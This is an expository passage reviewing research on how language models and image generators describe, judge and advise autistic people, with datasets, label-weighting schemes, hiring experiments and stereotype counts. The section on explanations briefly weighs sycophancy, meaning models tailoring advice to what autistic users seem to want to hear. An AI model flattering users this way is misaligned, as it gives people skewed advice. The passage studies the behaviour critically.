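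Developers of open models often release versions from before and after the later training, so researchers could compare the two. The earlier version might need a few sample rewrites in the prompt, because it has not learned to follow instructions. Researchers would also need a third voice, such as a left-handed writer's, to test whether models invent grievances for autistic writers in particular or for anyone with a label.

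### AUTALIC

To test whether models recognise hostility towards autistic people, researchers need examples that people have already judged. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences from 192 Reddit forums by searching for words such as "autis", "ASD" and "neurodiver". They also kept any sentences immediately before and after each one, because a remark's meaning often depends on context.

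Nine undergraduates, at least three of whom considered themselves neurodivergent, labelled the sentences. They first attended an orientation on the history of prejudice against autistic people, the medical model and neurodiversity. It explained that "At least I am not autistic", unlike "I am not autistic", expresses relief at not being autistic. Three students judged each sentence as ableist, not ableist or in need of more context, and the majority label became the official one. By this standard, 242 sentences, about 10%, were ableist.

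The students often disagreed, with chance-corrected agreement averaging only 0.25. In a preliminary study with other labelling schemes, annotators who judged the same sentences twice agreed with their own earlier judgements no more than chance would predict.

Rizvi and colleagues then gave four language models the sentences with their context and asked whether each was ableist. They scored the answers with F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the students also considered ableist, and recall is the share of ableist sentences that the model flagged:

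F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that flagged every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, for an F1 of about 0.18. The models' scores depended partly on how the question was worded:

| Model | Asked if the sentence was "ableist toward autistic people" | Asked if it was "anti-autistic" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.34 |
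| Gemma 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Three of the four models did only slightly better than flagging everything would have, or did worse. DeepSeek did much better, but its chance-corrected agreement with the students was still only 0.11, and the four models averaged 0.09. Adding definitions and examples from the students' orientation made little difference to most scores. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which was small even at the time of the tests.

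A version of BERT that the researchers trained on 80% of the AUTALIC sentences scored 0.90 on the rest. This is surprisingly high for a task on which trained people agree so little. The test portion would have contained only about 48 ableist sentences. If the score is an average of the results for ableist and harmless sentences, weighted by how many there are of each, a program that never flagged anything would get about 0.85. Rizvi and colleagues warn that the trained version still flagged too many harmless sentences for use in content moderation.

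### Flagging autistic people and missing contempt

The models in these studies flagged harmless sentences and missed ableist ones. If content moderators relied on such models, the first error could silence autistic people and the second would leave insults in place.

AUTALIC examines sentences on which the students agreed unanimously but the models did not. Llama 3 flagged 42 of them that no student considered ableist, and 29 of those came from discussions among autistic people. Many contained words such as "burden" or "harm". Llama 3 flagged one sentence that reports an organisation's view that "autistic people are broken", even though it was also given the next sentence, in which the writer rejects that view.

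The figure of 29 out of 42 suggests that autistic people's own conversations are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, but confirming this requires knowing what share of all the harmless sentences they make up. Much of AUTALIC comes from forums for autistic people. If such conversations made up 69% of the harmless sentences, Llama 3 would have flagged them no more often than the others.

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues used the same dataset to study the reasons that four small models gave for their labels. The models often labelled "aspie" and "autie" as ableist, even when the writers were describing themselves. "Aspie" comes from Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis. Some autistic people now consider the word outdated or offensive, while others use it with affection. The models also failed to flag sentences that presented autism as a deficit or illness, although the prompt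 for some runs included 58 examples of such language that people had labelled ableist.

Both errors would occur if models relied on offensive words and gave too little weight to who was speaking and why. Slurs are easy to detect, but "At least I am not autistic" contains no offensive word. Medical language may go unflagged because much of the models' training text treats it as neutral.

The models' stated reasons support this account less well than the paper suggests, because the prompt asked for an explanation "in under five words". A model can name a keyword in four words, but it can hardly explain that an autistic speaker is quoting somebody she disagrees with. Even within that limit, Gemma 2 gave the reason "Figurative language, not harmful" for a sentence comparing talk with non-autistic people to a game of chess played with an invisible colour. Mistral and DeepSeek misread the same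 sentence.

The patterns in the labels are stronger evidence, and Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026) found them again in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*. They tested eight models of up to 20 billion parameters, with seven prompts each. On average, the models flagged 53% of the ableist sentences, but only 17% of the sentences they flagged were ableist by the annotators' standard. Models flagged reclaimed words such as "aspie" in 68% of the cases where autistic annotators had not.

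Under one prompt, the models had to work out whether the speaker belonged to the autistic community, then look at how any offensive words were used, and finally consider the harm. With this prompt, they no longer avoided the question by replying that a sentence was not about autism. But only 13% of the explanations sampled under this prompt discussed the speaker's identity, compared with none when the models were given a plain definition of the task. These percentages are rough because the sample had only 92 explanations in total.

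In one example, a person asks, "Is that an aspie thing that it bothers me this much". The model OpenThinker identified "aspie" as a reclaimed word and the writer as a likely member of the autistic community, but still flagged the sentence because the writer sounded distressed. It treated the writer's distress as harm to autistic people, so keyword matching can't fully explain the error.

Three of the study's seven prompts told the models that they were autistic, or a person with autism. Under these prompts, the models agreed about equally with autistic and non-autistic annotators (0.099 and 0.098), and they matched the official labels less well than when given only a definition.

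*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a larger model, GPT-4o. In the study, 108 disabled people with training in diversity studies compared GPT-4o's comments on ableism in short stories with comments that combined several people's views, believing that an AI had written both. They agreed with the two sets about equally and preferred GPT-4o's. Fluent writing may explain some of that preference, and explaining what is wrong with a story is easier than deciding whether an ambiguous sentence is ableist. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the much more capable models of late 2026 make the same errors as small ones.

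### What the questionnaires can show

The models in *Beyond Keywords* all scored below the autistic range on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, but those low scores are not evidence of prejudice. The 2026 study shows that the scores are also unstable. Four of the nine models it scored reached the clinical range on the ordinary questionnaire, and six did when the researchers reworded the statements and mixed them with unrelated ones.

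Rizvi and colleagues disguised a questionnaire about attitudes in the same way, with statements such as "People with autism should not have children". Six of the nine models gave less accepting answers to the disguised version. The researchers conclude that models recognise the original questionnaires and give socially desirable answers, while the disguised versions reveal bias against autistic people.

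Hidden bias is one possible explanation, but some models may have become confused, because the disguise changed the wording, the order and the surrounding statements all at once. To detect careless answers, the researchers had added 52 statements that were plainly false of a language model, such as "I am a dishwasher". Gemma 3 agreed with 48 of them and a version of Llama 3 with 44. A model that agrees with nearly everything will agree with both friendly and hostile statements, so its score moves towards the middle of the scale and it appears less accepting.

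The researchers flagged those two models but kept their scores. They excluded OpenThinker and Phi-4 Mini, which had each agreed with only one of the false statements. This seems backwards, because a careful respondent would reject false statements. The scores are weak evidence of hidden attitudes until someone repeats the analysis with OpenThinker and Phi-4 Mini included and the two flagged models left out.

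### Whose labels count

All these results come from comparing models with human labels, so they depend on whose labels the researchers treat as correct. A majority vote gives an informed judgement and a careless one equal weight. *label from Somewhere* (2026), a study of the people who label data for AI developers, criticises the usual methods more broadly for treating annotators as interchangeable when their social position affects their judgements.

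The published counts from AUTALIC show that majority voting discarded many "ableist" labels. The nine students assigned that label 1,023 times, but the 242 officially ableist sentences can account for at most 726 of those, three per sentence. At least 297 other sentences, more than the number officially labelled ableist, must therefore have been considered ableist by one student who was outvoted by two others. If the outvoted student was often the only autistic person in the group, the official labels would reflect what non-autistic students found offensive.

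*Annotator Positionality as Signal* tries to correct this by giving some annotators more weight. Each annotator took the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, the questionnaire about attitudes and an Implicit Association Test about autism. The researchers rescaled each result to run from 0 to 1, reversed the last so that a high number meant little bias, and combined them:

trust = (autistic traits + acceptance + low implicit bias) / 3

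weight = trust / average trust in the annotator's team

A sentence counts as ableist if the weighted average of the votes exceeds 0.5, where "ableist" is 1 and "not ableist" is 0. The weights ranged from 0.881 to 1.168. Suppose that the annotator with the highest weight considers a sentence ableist and the other two do not. Since the three weights must add up to 3, the weighted average is:

1.168 / 3 ≈ 0.39

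In a team of three, weights in this range can never overturn a two-to-one vote, so they don't help an autistic annotator whom the other two outvote. The paper nevertheless reports that models agreed slightly less with the weighted labels than with the majority labels, by 0.012 on average, and concludes that majority voting underweights autistic perspectives. Since weighting can't change the result when all three annotators vote, any difference must have another source, perhaps sentences with a missing label.

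Weighting by autistic traits alone made no significant difference, and weighting by acceptance alone had the opposite effect to weighting by the combined score. The most accepting annotators tended to label fewer sentences as ableist, so being autistic, accepting autistic people and being quick to see prejudice are not the same thing. The combined score depends heavily on the implicit test, even though psychologists dispute whether such tests measure prejudice. A simpler remedy would have been to leave out the labels of one annotator, who gave nearly every sentence a label other than neutral and agreed with nobody.

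The deeper dispute is about what the labels measure. In one contested sentence, the writer claims that a behavioural therapy can benefit "low-functioning autists" who can't speak or use the toilet alone. In another, the writer insists that autistic people "still have to learn basic etiquette". An annotator objected to the second because its writer expects nothing of non-autistic people in return, an objection close to Milton's argument. A parent of someone like Owen might write the sentence about therapy in good faith, though many autistic adults condemn both the therapy and the term "low-functioning".

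Some of the 2026 prompts told models to view autism as a valid difference rather than a deficit. A model that follows this instruction takes one side in a continuing debate. There are good reasons to favour that side when judging what demeans autistic people, but researchers should then describe the score as agreement with the neurodiversity view.

Giving autistic people more say would not produce a single answer either. The three annotators whom the 2026 study classed as autistic, based on their questionnaire scores, had an agreement score of only 0.21. In the rewriting study, two autistic annotators judged 100 contested sentences and disagreed on 52, about as many as if they had answered at random. Consulting one autistic person therefore can't settle the hardest cases, though autistic people may disagree less often about ordinary insults, since these sentences were already contested.

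In *From granular grief to binary belief*, a 2025 study, Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues had six people label anti-autistic language. Their agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate after they discussed their reasons and simplified the labels. But discussion can also lead people in the minority to give way. The AUTALIC dataset includes every annotator's separate labels, so other researchers can compare a model's labels with each person's and see whose they match. All nine annotators were university students, so the dataset can't show what autistic people who need daily support would find offensive.

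## Where the stereotypes come from and what might reduce them

There are four plausible explanations for how models describe and advise autistic people. Models may repeat the text about autism they were trained on, or preference training may have made them cautious. They may also fit their answers to what an autistic user seems likely to want to hear, or overgeneralize from real averages. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

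### Text about autism

Clinicians, parents and journalists may have written most of the text about autism that models learn from. If so, models would describe autistic people as these writers do. Park and colleagues cite earlier work for the broader claim that models are trained mainly on writing by non-autistic people, which is almost certainly true because only about one person in a hundred is autistic. But that doesn't establish who wrote the much smaller body of text about autism, and they give no figures for it.

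If the stereotypes come from training text, they should exist before any preference training, in which models learn from raters' choices between answers. The embedding tests by Brandsen and colleagues fit this prediction. The encoders they tested had learned from text without preference training, and many linked autism with danger and fixation.

Training a model on more writing by autistic people would not necessarily improve its advice. Autistic people often write that parties exhaust them, and bad evenings probably prompt more forum posts than good ones. Training on those posts might make a model even more likely to advise Nadia to stay at home.

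### Cautious raters

Wohn and colleagues suggest that preference training sets how much risk a model's advice allows. Suppose that raters see two replies to a tired autistic user, one suggesting rest and the other suggesting that she go out. If they find the first a little kinder, training makes such replies more common. For one common form of this training, theory gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (odds that raters prefer the answer)^k

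The value of k is larger when developers let the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a model recommends rest half the time, so the old odds are 1. If raters prefer that advice in 60% of comparisons, their odds are 1.5. With k = 5, the new odds are 1 × 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model recommends rest 88% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce very one-sided advice.

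This explanation predicts similar caution towards users who mention epilepsy or deafness. It also predicts that disclosing autism will affect advice in ways that stereotyped traits do not explain, which fits the weak correlations in the advice audit. However, GPT-4o-mini more often advised autistic users to push for their own unusual idea and to demand that a coworker stop an annoying habit, which is the opposite of what general caution would produce. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), the rewriting study, attributes its models' failures to alignment training, but its clearest stereotypes came from a model tuned to be uncensored.

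### Guessing what the user wants to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Two of the 11 people Wohn and colleagues interviewed thought they saw it in the answers to autistic users. The researchers say their audit supports this impression, because disclosing autism led to advice that autistic people would stereotypically agree with. But a model that had learned the stereotype would give the same advice, so the audit is not evidence for sycophancy over the other explanations.

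A model also needs some expectation about autistic users before it can flatter them. That expectation most likely comes from text or from real averages, so sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation, though it could make the effect larger. A good test would change who is asking. If Nadia's manager asks whether to encourage her to come for a drink, the model is no longer answering Nadia, so advice to leave her at home should become less common if sycophancy contributes.

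### Real averages, stated too broadly

Some of what models write about autistic people is true on average. Most autistic people have sensory sensitivities, and clinicians diagnose more males than females. GPT-3.5 exaggerated this sex difference by nearly always choosing a man as the autistic character in mixed groups.

A model can exaggerate by always giving the likelier answer, which turns a 60–40 split into 100–0. This is unlikely to have caused the audit's results, because Wohn and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 1.0. At that setting, a model gives each answer about as often as its probabilities imply, so the large shifts were already present in the probabilities.

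If real averages are the cause, advice should change only where autistic and non-autistic people differ. The embedding tests found, on average, a link between autism and dishonesty, which does not fit this explanation because many people consider honesty a common strength of autistic people. Nobody can check the prediction for most of the audit's dilemmas without knowing what autistic people would choose. Wohn and colleagues call for a large collection of autistic and non-autistic people's ratings of models' answers, which would help.

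### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could give the invitation dilemmas to the same model before and after preference training, then vary what the user discloses. In this table, "the shift" means the rise in advice to decline when the user mentions the condition:

| Main cause | Before preference training | User mentions epilepsy, not autism | Autistic user says she wants to go |
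|---|---|---|---|
| Text about autism | The shift is already there | The shift depends on what people write about epilepsy | Some of the shift remains |
| Preference training | Little or no shift | A similar shift | Some of the shift remains |
| Guessing what users want | Probably a smaller shift | A shift only if the model expects such users to want rest | The shift disappears |
| Real averages | The shift is already there | A shift only if people with epilepsy really go out less | The shift mostly disappears |

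The OLMo 2 models would suit this experiment because their developer, the research institute Ai2, has published their training text and versions from different stages of training. Researchers could also count the passages about autism by type of writer, retrain a small model on a different mixture of text and see whether its advice changed. Phutane and colleagues used one of the OLMo 2 models in their study of hiring conversations.

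### Building double empathy into models

Park and colleagues propose that developers design models around Milton's thesis that misunderstanding comes from both sides. They give the example of the model output "Autistic people might struggle with looking at the broad picture." In their preferred version, non-autistic people might focus on the broad picture instead of the details, while "autistic people might prefer to concentrate on the details". The model would then suggest approaches that value both styles.

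The new sentence is more respectful because it no longer treats one group as the standard that the other fails to meet. But it still stereotypes autistic people by attributing a trait to them in general, and it now does the same to non-autistic people. It also replaces a difficulty with a preference, which would be wrong for someone who wants to see the broad picture and can't.

Their other suggestions depend less on generalisations. In a group chat, each person could choose a style, such as direct or metaphorical, and a model would translate between them. When a misunderstanding arose, the program would prompt the sender with "Would you like to rephrase?" and offer to help the receiver ask a clarifying question. After a conversation, both people could rate its clarity, comfort and effort. These tools would respond to what people say about themselves, so they could be useful even if Milton's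 thesis is wrong.

Park and colleagues did not test these ideas, and they caution developers against treating them as direct instructions for changing models. A trial could assign pairs of one autistic and one non-autistic person to a chat program that prompts both people, only the autistic person, or neither, then count the remaining misunderstandings.

### More text and labels from autistic people

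Park and colleagues also want developers to hire more autistic people and train models on more of their writing. These proposals are also untested. Autistic annotators in the AUTALIC work disagreed with one another, so developers would still have to decide whose judgement to follow.

Phutane and colleagues did some of this for disability in general. Four experts with personal experience of disability helped the team refine its definitions of eight harms. The team then trained a small version of Llama to detect these harms in hiring conversations. On 60 conversations reserved for a final test, the model's F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, depending on the harm.

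Such a detector can help researchers compare models, but it would make a poor filter because it would block nearly every conversation about a disabled candidate. By the study's definitions, 99.7% of those conversations contained at least one harm, as did 43.3% of conversations about candidates with no stated identity.

### Settings and descriptions

Wohn and colleagues suggest a slider that would let users choose between caution and encouragement. It might work by activation steering. In this technique, researchers find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes encouraging answers from cautious ones, then add more or less of that pattern while the model writes. Wohn and colleagues cite earlier work on steering chatbots but did not build the slider.

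Even a working slider could leave the stereotype in place. If autistic and non-autistic users both chose the middle setting, the model might still tell a larger share of the autistic users to go home. A test should therefore measure the difference in advice between the two groups at every setting, especially the default, which many people would never change.

Several interviewees preferred to describe their traits instead of disclosing autism. The audit offers indirect evidence on whether this reduces stereotyped advice. Users who called themselves introverted were less often advised to decline invitations than users who disclosed autism. For dates, however, users who stated the stereotyped trait were advised to stay at home more often than users who disclosed autism, so replacing the label with a single blunt trait can replace one stereotype with another.

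A fuller description might work better. Nadia could write, "Loud rooms tire me after an hour, but I want to see my friends." The audit did not include prompts like this. Leaving out the label does not guarantee that a model will ignore autism. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that hiring software can infer a disability from other details about a candidate.

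### GPT-4 and the autism CV

Researchers have tested written instructions as one remedy, in a hiring experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank two versions of a CV for a student research job at a large software company. The CV belonged to one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science.

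The control CV left out everything related to disability. Each of the other versions added four achievements: a finalist place for a leadership award, a scholarship, a seat on a diversity panel and membership of a student association. All four items named autism in one version, and deafness, blindness, depression, cerebral palsy or disability in general in the others. GPT-4 compared each of these CVs with the control ten times. Each should always have ranked above the control, because it contained everything in the control plus the four achievements.

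The researchers repeated the comparisons with a customised version of GPT-4. They customised it by writing standing instructions, though they describe this as training. The instructions included reviewing CVs "through the lens of disability justice and diversity" and avoiding assumptions about people's abilities.

| Disability named in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first by the customised version (of 10) |
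|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| All (of 60) | 15 | 37 |

GPT-4 ranked the autism CV first in none of ten comparisons. Choosing at random would produce that result about one time in a thousand. One of its explanations gave "less emphasis on leadership roles" as a weakness of the autism CV, although that CV had the additional leadership award.

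Further trials showed that GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability. It may have penalised diversity work, which came up 290 times in its explanations for the disability CVs and 113 times in those for the control. But the blindness CV listed the same kinds of achievement and came first five times, so the word "autism" probably mattered too. Ten trials per CV are too few to measure the difference precisely.

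The instructions clearly helped overall, but the result for autism is uncertain. If the two versions of GPT-4 were equally likely to rank the autism CV first, the customised version would still account for all three first places about 11% of the time. The deafness CV gained the most, and the depression CV did not gain at all. No trial compared a disabled candidate with a better-qualified one, so the results can't show whether the instructions made GPT-4 fairer or just more favourable to any CV that mentioned disability.

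### Newer hiring studies

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* still describes disability bias in AI hiring as underexamined. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) ran a much larger test than Glazko and colleagues did. They asked five models, including GPT-4o-mini, to choose among three candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates had the same name, gender, race and qualifications, and differed only in whether they reported a disability, reported having none or declined to answer.

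Across about 102,000 trials, all five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. One of Mistral's explanations relied on the assumption that this candidate would be more adaptable and confident. Autism appears in the study only as one item in a long definition of disability, so the study didn't test how the models would treat a candidate who disclosed being autistic.

The hiring conversations collected by Phutane and colleagues do separate autism from other disabilities, and they come from models released after GPT-4. Praise was what most distinguished how autistic candidates were treated. One conversation generated by Gemini 2.5 included speculation that a candidate might be "someone who writes bug-free code". Such praise could help a candidate get a job but then make ordinary mistakes look like failures. The study measured what the simulated managers said but not whom they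 hired, so it cannot show whether autistic candidates would fare better than they did with GPT-4.

### Do newer models do better?

These hiring studies used different tasks, so comparing them cannot show a trend. Gupta and Buryi's low stereotyping scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are encouraging but unreliable. Repeating the advice audit would be more informative. Three of its six models had openly available weights (the internal numbers that define a model), so researchers could rerun those models and compare them with their successors.

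AI laboratories publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and safety test results. Cards from Anthropic and OpenAI have included scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias that covers disability. Many of its questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, but give too little information to tell, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model could answer all of these correctly and still advise Nadia to go home, because a request for advice seldom has one correct answer.

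Automated moderation tools can't replace such tests. Phutane and colleagues ran their hiring conversations through four tools, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, and none flagged anything. Developers build these tools to detect abuse and hatred, but a manager in the conversations could politely question a candidate's competence.

### The same question in image generators

Researchers have tested older and newer versions of image generators in the same way, though these are a different kind of model. Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum in DALL-E, Stable Diffusion, SDXL, and Midjourney*, gave four generators 53 prompts about autistic people and autism. They scored each picture from 0 to 10 by counting stereotypes, such as a male figure, a child, isolation, sadness or a puzzle piece. Many autistic people dislike the puzzle piece because it suggests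 something incomplete.

They extended the work in 2025. Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues, in *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum in Janus-Pro-7B*, tested newer generators, added Janus-Pro and used control prompts that left out autism or replaced it with "neurotypicality". These are the average numbers of stereotypes per picture:

| Generators compared | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, April 2024 and August 2025 | 2.91 | 3.53 |
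| Midjourney 5.1 and 7 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
| SDXL and FLUX.1 Pro | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.6 and 3.5 | 3.92 | 2.74 |
| Two versions of Janus-Pro | 3.36 | 3.28 |
| Average of the five | 3.36 | 3.33 |

The researchers conclude that stereotyping stayed about the same while picture quality improved, and the overall average supports this. They also write that no generator changed significantly, but their statistical results show that Stable Diffusion improved significantly and DALL-E became slightly but significantly worse. The figures for individual generators may not be fully reliable, because the paper gives the highest of the newer scores to FLUX in one passage and to Midjourney in another.

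Control pictures had far fewer of the stereotypes. Part of that gap was inevitable, since a picture of people in general is unlikely to include a puzzle piece. But the autistic people were also more often alone or busy with objects, and less often interacting with one another, than the people in the control pictures.

The researchers mainly attribute the stereotypes to biased training pictures, but the almost complete absence of medical themes does not fully fit that explanation. Studies have found that the media often present autism as a medical matter, so the generators did not reproduce every common way of depicting it.

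Instructions to avoid stereotypes also worked poorly. When the prompt asked for a picture of autism "without using a puzzle theme", every generator except Janus-Pro included a puzzle. DALL-E sometimes wrote that it would choose a different scene to avoid stereotypes, then used some of them in the picture. GPT-3.5 was similarly inconsistent, combining inclusive phrases with a description of autism as a deficit. The researchers suspect that the word "puzzle" affected the images more than the word "without". Language models usually handle negation better, so telling them to avoid a particular stereotype may be more effective.

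Autism is usually invisible, so an accurate picture of an autistic person could look like a picture of anybody. Wodziński and colleagues doubt that an image generator can make the person recognisable as autistic without using a stereotype. Language models do not have this problem, because a story can state that a character is autistic and give her any friends, habits and ambitions.
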